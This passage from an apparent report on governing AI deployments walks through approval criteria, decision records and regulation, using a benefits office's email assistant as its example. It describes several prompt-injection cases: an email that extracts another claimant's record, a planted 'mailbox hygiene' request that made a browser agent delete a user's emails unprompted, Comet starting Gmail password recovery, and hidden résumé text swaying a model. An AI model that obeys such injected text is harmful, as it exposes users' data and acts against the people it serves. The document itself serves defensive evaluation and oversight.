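The office can use AIVSS's ten factors as a checklist when it looks for dangerous permissions. For the approval decision, the five answers in the table are more informative than any of these scores. The US cybersecurity agency CISA similarly assessed EchoLeak with three short answers, which the GCVE record lists: nobody was known to be exploiting the flaw, attackers could automate exploitation, and the technical impact was total.

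### Three kinds of acceptance criteria

A rating says how serious a finding is. An acceptance criterion, which the office sets before testing, says what it will tolerate.

The most obvious criterion is a maximum success rate for attacks, with the scenarios, number of attempts and degree of confidence specified. For example, the office might require that in each scenario with serious harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is no more than 1% per attempt, which takes about 300 attempts without a success. Such a limit makes versions of the assistant easy to compare, but it is also easy to meet if the test attacks are weak. It also implies that some successes are tolerable, which is a strange thing to agree to when a success could let strangers read case files.

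For harms like that, the office can list outcomes that must be impossible by design. For example, no session may read a second claimant's record, and the model may never choose a reply's recipient or edit bank details. The reviewers test these rules with the program that stands in for the model. Even then, the outcomes are impossible only under certain assumptions, for instance that the database has no bug and that the software has identified the sender correctly. Ordinary code can also enforce rules only about things it can recognise, such as a case number, and it has no general way to recognise misleading advice.

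A safety case (or security case, when attackers are the concern) is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. For the assistant, one claim might be that a planted letter is unlikely to cost a claimant money. The evidence would include the test results, a clerk's check of every deadline and the office's power to pay late. This format can combine evidence that can't be reduced to a single number, and it lets a reader see which assumptions would undermine the conclusion if they were false. But a capable writer can argue for almost anything, so the office should assign someone to look for gaps in the draft and require a reply to each objection.

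| Criterion | Suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum success rate | Frequent, reversible harm | Weak attacks produce a good number |
| Harm impossible by design | Irreversible harm that code can block | A false assumption about the surrounding software |
| Safety or security case | Harm that depends on people, procedures and several safeguards | A persuasive argument for a decision already made |

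The benefits office needs all three. The design rules come first because a system that breaks one should not go live, even if its success rates are excellent.

### The possible decisions

The director can approve the assistant outright if it meets every criterion. More often, some results will be good and others poor or missing, in which case she can approve it with conditions. Each condition should specify a task and who is responsible for it, such as "A clerk compares every deadline with the case system before sending, and the team leader checks 20 replies a week." A condition such as "staff will remain vigilant" is worthless because nobody can tell whether staff have met it. Each condition also needs a consequence if it isn't met, usually that the assistant stops sending replies.

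A limited trial gives the assistant to fewer people, or restricts it to simpler tasks, for a fixed time. This limits how many people an attack could harm, but doesn't protect the claimants in the trial. The office should use the trial to learn something that testing on an isolated copy can't show, such as whether clerks still read drafts carefully after a month. A trial without incidents is weak evidence of security, because attackers may not have noticed the assistant or may be waiting until it handles more cases. The office should set an end date and decide which events would stop the trial early. Otherwise, the trial may gradually become the normal service without anyone deciding that it should.

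If somebody can name the missing repair or test and say when it will be finished, the director can postpone the decision. Otherwise she should refuse approval. Repeated postponement keeps staff working on a system that may never be acceptable, though it is tempting when a project has powerful supporters. Refusal can apply to a single function. For example, the office might reject automatic replies about individual cases and still let the assistant explain which form to use.

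### Who accepts the remaining risk

Whichever form of approval she chooses, some risk remains, and a named person has to accept it. The project's own team is badly placed to do so. Its members have promised a launch date and spent months on the assistant. They will get the credit if it shortens the queue, but other people would lose their privacy if it leaked a record. Even honest people who want a launch tend to read an unclear result as a pass. The team should explain the system and propose repairs, and somebody else should judge whether the repairs are enough.

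The person who approves the deployment needs the authority to stop the launch, the money to pay for further safeguards, and responsibility for what happens to claimants. At the benefits office, this is the director. The reviewers shouldn't sign in her place, because they would then have a reason to defend the assistant at the next review. The contractor can't sign either, although its contract may require it to pay for some of the damage.

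OWASP suggests dividing the work in larger organisations. A senior board, which includes the heads of security, legal affairs and privacy, decides which kinds of agent the organisation allows and which safeguards each level of risk requires. A separate committee classifies each system and sends the riskiest ones to the board for approval. A city office could manage with the director, the city's privacy officer and one person from outside the project. The risk the director accepts falls mostly on claimants, who have no say in it, so the record should include the privacy officer's objections even if the director overrules them. In some cases, a regulator can block the launch whatever the director decides.

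### Anthropic's browser agent

Few organisations publish enough to show how they decided to release a system with a known weakness. Anthropic did so for a Chrome extension that lets its model Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms under the user's own logins. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a pilot of the extension in August 2025.

Before the pilot, Anthropic attacked the extension with 123 test cases in 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case, Claude read an email with a fake request from the user's employer to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene", and deleted the user's emails without asking the user first. The safeguards stopped that attack. They also reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero in tests of four browser-specific attack types, such as hidden form fields.

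Anthropic ran the tests in an experimental mode in which Claude acts without asking for approval each time. By default, the extension asked before risky actions such as purchases. Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, blocked financial websites and some other categories, and advised against using the extension on sites with medical, legal or other sensitive information. Before a wider release, it wanted to look for more kinds of attack and bring the rates "much closer to zero", without saying how close.

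The release then widened in two steps:

| Date | Who could use it | Attack success with safeguards | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% | 123 cases in 29 scenarios |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% (Claude Opus 4.5) | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment |
| By August 2026 | All paying subscribers | 0% (Opus 5), 0.3% (Fable 5) | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers |

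The tests differ, so the fall from 11.2% to 1.4% reflects changes in both the system and the attacks. The November test also measured Opus 4.5 with the original safeguards and found a rate of 7.6%, so most of the improvement for this model came from better safeguards. Even so, Anthropic wrote at the time that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* later showed how much the November figure had depended on the attacker. The attacks in Anthropic's first test no longer worked against its newest models, so the company replaced it with a harder test. On that test, Opus 4.5 with the November 2025 safeguards failed 16.7% of the time, about 12 times the published 1.4%. Some settings and the judging method had also changed, but the gap is so wide that better attacks probably explain much of it. Subscribers who joined in November were more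 exposed to skilled attackers than the published rate indicated.

The same caution applies to the zero for Opus 5. In the meantime, Anthropic had relaxed one of the pilot's restrictions. By default, the extension now approves actions itself if an automatic check finds them safe, though users can switch this off. Anthropic developed, tested and approved the extension, and named no outside approver in its announcements.

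#### Two other releases

Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, was already in use in August 2025 when researchers showed that an injected instruction could make it start password recovery for the user's Gmail account. Perplexity tried to fix the flaw, but Comet was still vulnerable. Comet's users learned of the flaw after they had given the browser access to their accounts, whereas Anthropic restricted who could test its extension, and those testers could know its failure rate before they began. Nobody in these accounts put both products through the same test, so they don't show that Comet was easier to attack. The failed repair does show why an approver should ask for a retest instead of accepting a supplier's word that a flaw is fixed.

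OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite the 3.77% failure rate in its own indirect tests. Because OpenAI supplies the model to other companies, much of the approval decision falls to whoever connects it to a mailbox, which at the benefits office is again the director.

### Releasing with known weaknesses

Anthropic argued that its own staff could not imitate the variety of websites, requests and attacks in real browsing, and that a small trial would reveal attacks its tests had missed. It also pointed out that other companies were already releasing browser agents, and hoped to share what it learned with them. The extension with its new safeguards did better than Anthropic's existing tool for operating a computer. Another reason for the trial is that no test can prove a language model will resist every injection. An approver who insisted on proof would never approve anything, and people would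 go without a service that might help them. The current way of working also has risks, such as clerks sending letters to the wrong address.

Willison (2025) replied on the day of the announcement that 11.2% was "still a catastrophic failure rate". Without completely reliable protection, he found it hard to imagine that releasing such an agent was a good idea. One attacker can publish the same hidden text on thousands of pages, and a trial also puts outsiders at risk because participants' inboxes contain other people's emails. Competition is also a weak reason to accept a risk, because every company can point to the others. Developers can learn a good deal by paying skilled attackers to test an isolated copy, without risking real emails.

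The two sides disagree less about the failure rate than about what the agent can do when it fails. A rate of 11.2% is a nuisance if the agent can only fill in a draft, but dangerous if it can empty a bank account. Anthropic tried to limit the harm in its pilot by blocking sites and having the agent ask for confirmation. Consent also matters. Anthropic's participants volunteered, could read the failure rate and could uninstall the extension, whereas a claimant who needs money for rent can't go to another benefits office.

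The benefits office should therefore be stricter than Anthropic was. It shouldn't launch with any known way for a stranger to get someone's record, even for a short trial. It can accept a small chance of a wrong deadline, provided someone is likely to catch the error and the office can make up the loss.

### The benefits office's decision

The contractor has restricted record lookups, and the reviewers have finished their retests. The record fits on one page:

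| | |
|---|---|
| **System** | Email assistant, with the model version and settings listed in the review |
| **Finding** | A stranger's email obtained an invented claimant's record in 6 of 50 attempts. Rating: Critical |
| **Fix** | Each session can read only the sender's own case. Code sets the recipient. The assistant's account can no longer edit records |
| **Retest** | No success in 300 further attempts. A program in place of the model requested other claimants' records, and the database refused every request |
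| **Criteria not met** | Planted letter that causes a wrong deadline: no success in 50 attempts, but the criterion requires about 300 |
| **Decision** | Approved with conditions |
| **Conditions** | The assistant may answer general questions itself. For questions about a case, it writes a draft, and a clerk checks every date and amount in the case system before sending. The reviewers complete the missing 250 attempts by 30 November 2026. If any reply contains another person's details, the team leader switches the assistant off the same day |
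| **Remaining risk** | A clerk may miss a wrong deadline. Someone who takes over a claimant's email account may obtain that claimant's details. New attacks may succeed where the tested ones failed |
| **Objection** | The privacy officer wanted claimants to log in to read any reply about their case. The director will decide on this by 31 January 2027 |
| **Accepted by** | Director of the benefits office, 12 October 2026, on the advice of the reviewers and the privacy officer |
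| **Expires** | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the system changes |

The office is holding back automatic replies because it asked for evidence from 300 attempts in the deadline scenario and has only 50. The project manager may well ask why, since no attack in that scenario has worked. But if the office counted missing evidence as a pass, the easiest way to meet any criterion would be to test less.

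Because the approval has an expiry date, the assistant stops sending replies on 1 April unless the director signs again. Without that date, if everyone were busy in March, the assistant would keep running on an old decision until somebody found time to question it.

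## Laws and standards that require a review

So far, the director of the benefits office has followed rules that her own office set. A law may also require a review, depending on where the office is, what the assistant does and who supplied it. The main regimes differ in what somebody has to review, who checks the result and whether a bad finding can stop deployment:

| Regime | What somebody must review | Who checks | Can a bad finding stop deployment? |
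|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Resistance of "high-risk" AI systems to attack | Usually the provider itself | Yes, once the duty applies |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security of AI models and systems of any kind | Developer and operator | Only if a contract or law makes the standard binding |
| US authorisation to operate | Security of federal information systems | Assessors, then a senior official | Yes |
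| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal uses of AI with serious effects on people | The agency itself | Yes, unless the agency grants a waiver |
| US medical device law | Security of devices that can connect to the internet | The manufacturer, then the regulator | Yes, before sale |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Hacking ability of the most capable models | The National Security Agency, if the developer agrees | No |
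| American AI Security Act (a bill) | Dangerous abilities of the most capable models | The National Security Agency | Generally yes, if Congress passes it |

### The EU's duty to resist attacks

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal duty to protect AI systems from manipulation. Under Article 15(5), a high-risk AI system must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, it needs measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, evasion attacks, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model. An email that makes an assistant send out someone else's record is clearly an outsider's attempt to change its outputs, although the article doesn't mention prompt injection. The article sets no maximum attack success rate. The measures only have to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances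 and the risks", which leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever assesses the system.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The office's fraud model may well be one of these, since a high score could lead to someone losing a payment. The email assistant probably isn't, as long as it only explains rules and payment dates. The classification depends mainly on the system's purpose, so an assistant with access to thousands of case files can fall outside the duty even though an attack on it could do great harm. If the office later let the assistant judge whether a payslip proves a low income, the assistant would probably count as high-risk.

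The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers part of this gap. It requires the office to protect personal data in proportion to the risk, and to assess the consequences in advance if a new use of data is likely to put people at high risk. If the assessment shows a high risk that can't be reduced, the office must consult the data protection authority before it starts. The authority can prohibit the use, so it could stop the assistant even if Article 15(5) never applied.

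The "provider" is responsible for meeting Article 15(5). The Act's definition, which CEN-CENELEC repeats in its draft standard, includes anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name. An office that commissions a fraud model and runs it under the city's name may therefore be the provider, even if a contractor wrote all the code.

#### Self-assessment and outside assessment

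For most uses on the high-risk list, including benefits, the provider assesses its own system. It checks its documentation and quality management against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration that the system conforms. Outside assessments are carried out by notified bodies, which are organisations that national governments have authorised to assess products. They mainly assess biometric systems, such as face recognition, and AI in products, such as lifts, that already need outside assessment under other safety laws. The provider of a biometric system can usually choose self-assessment only if it has followed harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission has officially recognised for this purpose. Until such standards exist, the provider normally needs a notified body.

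EU lawmakers limited outside assessment partly because few organisations had experience of certifying AI. Self-assessment is also cheaper, and the people who built a system know where to look for weaknesses. But they want to launch it, and nobody outside has to read their test results before the launch. A provider that tried only a published list of attacks could truthfully report that almost none succeeded, even if the system were vulnerable to others.

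A provider may not sell a high-risk system or put it into service if it fails to meet Article 15(5). A notified body can refuse to certify such a system. National authorities can order a dangerous system off the market later, but by then an attacker may already have found the weakness.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of them were due to start. It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay gives providers time to prepare and standards bodies time to finish their work. In the meantime, an authority can launch a fraud model without showing that it meets Article 15(5).

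### The draft standard behind Article 15(5)

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, prEN 18282, is meant to give providers more detail than Article 15(5), which is only one paragraph long. The provider first determines the relevant circumstances, including the system's context, its assets and the conditions in which people will use it. It then identifies vulnerabilities specific to AI, the threats that could exploit them and the resulting risks. The next step is to take measures against those risks. For data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, the draft sorts the measures by whether they prevent an attack, detect it, respond to it, resolve it or control its effects.

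The draft's testing chapter covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality, exploitation of the model, and red-team tests. It also covers acceptance criteria and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. According to the draft's scope statement, the standard will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. These could be numerical limits or documented procedures, and a provider should find out which before planning its tests.

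The draft covers language models only briefly. It groups threats to generative AI under one heading, in about a page, and devotes about five pages to measures against the two kinds of poisoning. It also defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change from a typical one, which fits a doctored scan better than an email containing hidden instructions. Developers of email assistants would be wise to test thoroughly for prompt injection whatever the final text requires.

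If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible because many tools in the field are immature, but a provider that assesses itself also judges its own justification.

National standards bodies received the draft for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the target date. The catalogue lists a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027, though many comments could delay it. Even after publication, the standard must be cited in the EU's Official Journal before a provider that follows it can rely on a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the system meets the matching legal requirements unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The catalogue lists the draft as "Not Harmonized", so for now a provider can use it only as guidance.

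### ETSI's testing provisions

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, has been final since December 2025, and it covers the email assistant whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. The standard is voluntary unless a contract, procurement rule or law requires the office to follow it. Anyone who claims to conform must meet every applicable provision that uses "shall", while provisions that use "should" are recommendations.

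Under provision 5.2.5-1, developers "shall" ensure that every model, application and system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment. Under 5.2.5-2, operators "shall" do their own testing before deployment, with support from developers, so the benefits office can't rely on the contractor's results to conform. Under 5.2.5-2.1, both should use independent security testers with relevant technical skills, but this is a recommendation, so a developer whose own staff did all the testing could still conform.

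Provision 5.2.5-3 recommends but does not require that developers share their findings with operators. An operator may therefore have to test a system without knowing which attacks worked against its model.

The ETSI standard has no pass mark. It tells operators to choose their safeguards in light of the cost and their organisation's tolerance for risk. The office could find a serious weakness, accept it and go live without breaching the testing provisions. Some other provisions are stricter. An AI system's permissions on other systems must be limited to what it needs, so the database account that could edit case records would have breached the standard. If the office relies on a clerk to catch bad replies, it or the contractor must also verify the technical measures that support the clerk.

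The standard refers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for assessing conformance. If a supplier claims to conform, the office should ask who did the assessment and which published version of that specification they used.

### Authorisation in US federal agencies

A US federal agency normally can't put an information system into operation until a senior official has signed an authorisation to operate. The agency first classifies the system by how much harm a security failure could do. It then selects and implements controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. Assessors check the controls and report any weaknesses. They must be independent if a failure could do moderate or severe harm. The authorising official then accepts the remaining risk or refuses to sign.

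This process can stop an AI system only over weaknesses that the assessors look for. An assistant can have encrypted connections, strong passwords and complete logs and still follow instructions in a stranger's email. NIST is therefore preparing overlays, which adapt the catalogue's controls to particular kinds of AI system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), the project's web page, lists five planned use cases: language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for developers.

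NIST published a concept paper on the overlays in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026, but it has not yet published a full draft of any overlay. For now, an agency that wants to authorise an email assistant has to decide for itself how the general controls apply.

NIST renamed the COSAiS project COSIS on 20 October 2026. The change followed an executive order of 29 September, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most new documents. The order did not change which technologies federal law covers, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains. Older documents keep their wording, so anyone looking for federal rules now has to search under both names.

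#### High-impact uses

Agencies must also follow M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum on the use of AI from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* (2026), a use is high-impact when the AI's output is a main basis for a decision that legally binds or significantly affects people, such as whether someone gets a job.

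Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects. If a use doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency must stop it or get a waiver from its chief AI officer. The required testing mainly checks whether the AI works as intended and what harm it might do. An agency could probably pass without simulating an attack, so these requirements don't replace a security review.

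M-25-21 still applied in autumn 2026, but agencies have some freedom to decide what counts as high-impact. In August, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, urged agencies to use AI more. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM thinks AI that helps evaluate applicants probably isn't high-impact. According to ExecutiveGov, this is on the condition that the official who makes the decision must independently review the underlying record and not rely solely on the AI's summary.

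The reasoning holds if officials do this. Suppose an applicant hides text in a résumé that makes the model recommend her. An official who reads the whole résumé may notice that she lacks the required licence, but one who has already read 200 accurate summaries may just accept the next one. In the experiments on human approval described earlier, most people let a dangerous command through. Under the exemption, the agency could therefore skip the tests that M-25-21 would otherwise require and rely on a safeguard that may fail without anyone noticing.

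OMB's 2025 list includes some 3,600 federal uses of AI, nearly 70% more than a year earlier. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* also found that agencies differed widely in how many of these uses they reported as high-impact. Some of the variation must reflect their different work, since a space agency makes fewer decisions about individuals than a benefits agency. But an agency that wants to avoid the minimum practices also has a reason to classify a use as low-impact.

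#### Waivers

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) revised its AI policy in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement of the policy, including its list of prohibited uses. One prohibition bars staff from denying someone government benefits based solely on an AI output. To grant a waiver, the officer must consult other officials and document the reasons. A waiver can't override a law or a governmentwide policy such as M-25-21.

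In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". A waiver requires no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date. A department could give each waiver an end date, as the director of the benefits office did with her approval, and still grant the quick exceptions it may sometimes need, for instance during an attack on its own systems.

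### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep an insecure medical device off the market. Suppose software looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves urgent cases to the front of the queue. If an attacker altered the scans or flooded the software with false alarms, a patient might wait too long for treatment. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company that applies to sell a device with software that can connect to the internet must show that it has processes to keep the device secure. It must also submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities found after sale and a list of the software components.

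The manufacturer tests the device or pays someone else to do it. The FDA recommends a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in, and a report on how independent the testers were, how long they tried and what they found. FDA staff then review the evidence and can refuse to accept an incomplete application, ask for more tests or deny permission to sell the device.

The FDA's general guidance on device security deals mostly with conventional software. Its January 2025 draft guidance for devices with AI lists data poisoning, evasion and model theft among the threats manufacturers should consider. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, but a manufacturer that ignored it would have to convince the agency's reviewers that its own approach was good enough.

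The main strength of this regime is that the company can't lawfully sell the device until the FDA agrees, which gives it a strong incentive to fix weaknesses. The drawback is that patients may miss out on a useful device while the company repeats a test. The review can also miss risks, because FDA staff mostly rely on the manufacturer's evidence and can't examine every hospital network the device will join. A hospital that connects the software to its email system, for example, may create an attack path that nobody reviewed.

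### Tests of the most capable models

Another group of rules concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order requires the government to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

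*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these tests as assessments of offensive capability, meaning what a model could do to other people's systems. They don't measure whether a stranger could hijack the assistant used by the director of the benefits office. The results still matter if an attacker takes control of an agent, because a more capable model could do more damage.

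The government can't block a release on the basis of these tests. The order expressly rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The tests are also hard to judge from outside. The White House completed the framework in early August, but Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that many of the details were confidential, and CBS News (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Keeping some of it secret makes sense, because a detailed hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. But the government could disclose who takes part, how it handles disagreements and what happens after a worrying result without revealing any test questions.

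#### Who tests the testers

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the agency could tell if the threshold was badly chosen. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, act as assessors, while the agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and the agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. They could catch technical errors, but might hesitate to criticise the government department that funds them.

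Another concern is the independence of CAISI, which the government renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. When the department named it CAISI in June 2025, it asked the centre to test models and to guard against foreign regulation that would burden US companies. The centre relies on voluntary agreements for early access to models, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. None of this proves that the centre has softened a result, and its hijacking experiments were openly unflattering to a leading American model. But a customer who reads a favourable result can't rule out such pressure. It would help if the centre published its methods and outsiders repeated the main tests.

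#### The American AI Security Act

On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, a bill that would make government review compulsory. According to MeriTalk, developers of models covered by the bill would have to give the NSA access before the first release and after substantial modifications, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review, with a possible extension of another 30.

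A developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This exception protects companies from an agency that never answers, but it also lets a model through when the agency has too few staff to finish the review. The director of the benefits office made the opposite choice and held back automatic replies until the missing tests were complete. Her office could keep sending letters by hand in the meantime, whereas a developer that waits may lose customers to a competitor.

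The bill is with committees of the House of Representatives. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could introduce it again. Like the executive order, it focuses on what a model could help people do to others, so the benefits office would still have to do its own testing for prompt injection.

### Should review be voluntary or mandatory?

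One argument for voluntary review is speed. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that industry representatives argued the longer review period in the draft order would slow releases. Anthropic published two system cards in September 2026, so mandatory reviews of up to 60 days could easily overlap. A delay can also harm security when the new model resists attacks better than the one it replaces.

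Voluntary testers can change their methods as soon as they learn of a new attack, but a test written into law may remain required long after it stops being useful. If a law had required only published attacks, the tests would have missed most of the weakness that CAISI found with new ones. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring adaptive attacks and leaving the details to an agency. Another advantage of voluntary testing is that companies may be more open with a tester that can't block their product.

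A government that can withhold permission to deploy an AI system might also use that power to reward friendly companies and punish critics. Classified criteria would make such abuse hard to prove. Strict time limits and a right of appeal would reduce the risk but not remove it.

Supporters of mandatory review argue that a company expecting a bad result has the most reason to avoid a voluntary test, and that even a careful company may skip it if a competitor could release a similar model a month earlier. A legal requirement removes the disadvantage of testing first among companies subject to the same law. Representative Don Beyer criticised the June order for its voluntary approach, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

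Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. This is a good argument for having the government do some of the testing, but it doesn't show that testing must be compulsory, because a developer could give the NSA access voluntarily. To justify compulsion, he would need to show that important developers are refusing to take part or ignoring the findings. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders have little evidence about whether this is happening.

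The distinction between voluntary and compulsory review may also become less clear in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it creates a substantial system for reviewing models before release. If large customers start asking whether a model has been through the government's tests, developers may find it hard to refuse testing. Congress could also make an existing process compulsory more easily than it could create a new one.

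The EU's AI Act requires developers to test some models but not to get government approval before each release. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and protect them against theft and other attacks. The developers do this themselves, but the European Commission can investigate and, if necessary, restrict a model or have it withdrawn. This causes less delay than the American bill would, but a dangerous model may already be in use when the Commission reads the evidence.

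The case for mandatory review is strongest when the people at risk can't protect themselves. A patient can't inspect the software that reads her brain scan, so someone outside the project should have to check the evidence before launch. For frontier models, the case depends largely on how likely and how severe the harm would be. A month's delay is reasonable if a model could help someone attack a hospital network, but hard to justify for a minor update that adds no dangerous ability. Mandatory review therefore needs a clear threshold, and so far the NSA's threshold is classified.

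## When an approved system must be reviewed again

The director's approval covers one configuration of the benefits office's assistant, including its model version, hidden instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and the people it serves. A draft standard from CEN-CENELEC defines "configuration" more narrowly, as the parameters, system prompts, execution settings and integration settings that influence a model's behaviour. By that definition, the office could give a thousand advisers access to their clients' cases without changing the configuration, even though each adviser's email account would give attackers a new way in.

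### Changes that reopen the approval

How much reviewers have to retest depends on whether a change adds an attack path, worsens the harm an existing path could cause, or alters how the model responds to text. The smallest changes need only a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to check that a known weakness hasn't returned.

| Change | Retesting |
|---|---|
| The contractor rewords a greeting in the hidden instructions or installs a security fix | Regression test with known attacks and ordinary emails |
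| The office removes a permission | Check that the account has lost it, then a regression test |
| The contractor adds a source of documents or replaces an input filter | Regression test, plus new attacks on the affected paths |
| Somebody publishes a new kind of attack | A version of the attack adapted to each path it could use |
| The supplier replaces the model | Every test whose result depends on the model |
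| The office connects the payment system or gives a new group access to records | Full review, starting with the map of attack paths |

Even a reworded greeting needs a regression test, because nobody can reliably predict how different wording will affect a language model's output. Small changes can also add up, so after twenty of them, each with its own regression test, the assistant may differ a lot from the one the director approved. The expiry date on her approval ensures that somebody eventually examines the combined result.

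An approved system can change without anyone at the office changing it. As mentioned earlier, one researcher's supplier answered almost half of his batches with a different model version. The connecting software should therefore check the model version named in every response.

A newly published attack changes the risk even if the system stays the same. The office can assign one employee to follow the supplier's notices and the monthly updates to ATLAS, the public collection of attacks. ETSI's standard EN 304 223 requires developers to tell operators about AI threats the developers can't resolve. The employee compares each new attack with the map. If the attack could lead to a case file, the director can suspend record lookups until the reviewers have tried the attack on the system.

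### What the rules count as a change

Provision 5.4.1-2 of EN 304 223 recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again, but it doesn't define "major". Operators, by contrast, must rerun evaluations on released models and assess the risks of any new or altered setting.

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", even if the same organisation keeps using it. Article 3 defines this as a change after the system's release that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance, or a change to its intended purpose. Recital 128, which helps to interpret the Act but isn't binding, covers any change that "may affect" compliance. This broader wording matters when a supplier replaces a model, because nobody knows how well the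 new one resists attacks until someone tests it.

The Act requires no new assessment for systems that keep learning after release, if the provider planned the changes and the original assessment covered them. The office's fraud model could qualify if it learned automatically from new claims. But dishonest claimants could try to poison it through those claims, so the exempt changes could still be an attack path.

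The FDA lets medical device manufacturers get changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, their effects, and how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without submitting a new application. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). For the software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a plan might cover retraining on images from a new scanner, but not a new function that looks for tumours. If the plan's validation tests include no attacks, a poisoned update could pass them.

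ETSI's technical specification TS 104 008 has the broadest triggers:

| Rule | What counts as a change | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223, provision 5.4.1-2 | A "major" update | New security tests by the developer (recommended) |
| EU AI Act | An unforeseen change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | New conformity assessment of a high-risk system |
| FDA change control plan | A significant change outside the plan | New application to the FDA |
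| TS 104 008 | Every new model, scheduled reviews, and events such as data drift or security anomalies | New automated assessment |

None of these rules expressly lists an attack published elsewhere as a trigger for a new review. TS 104 008 comes closest, because it also calls for reassessment when new risks emerge, but its examples all show up in the system's own data. The office therefore has to add this trigger to its own rules.

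### Continuous auditing

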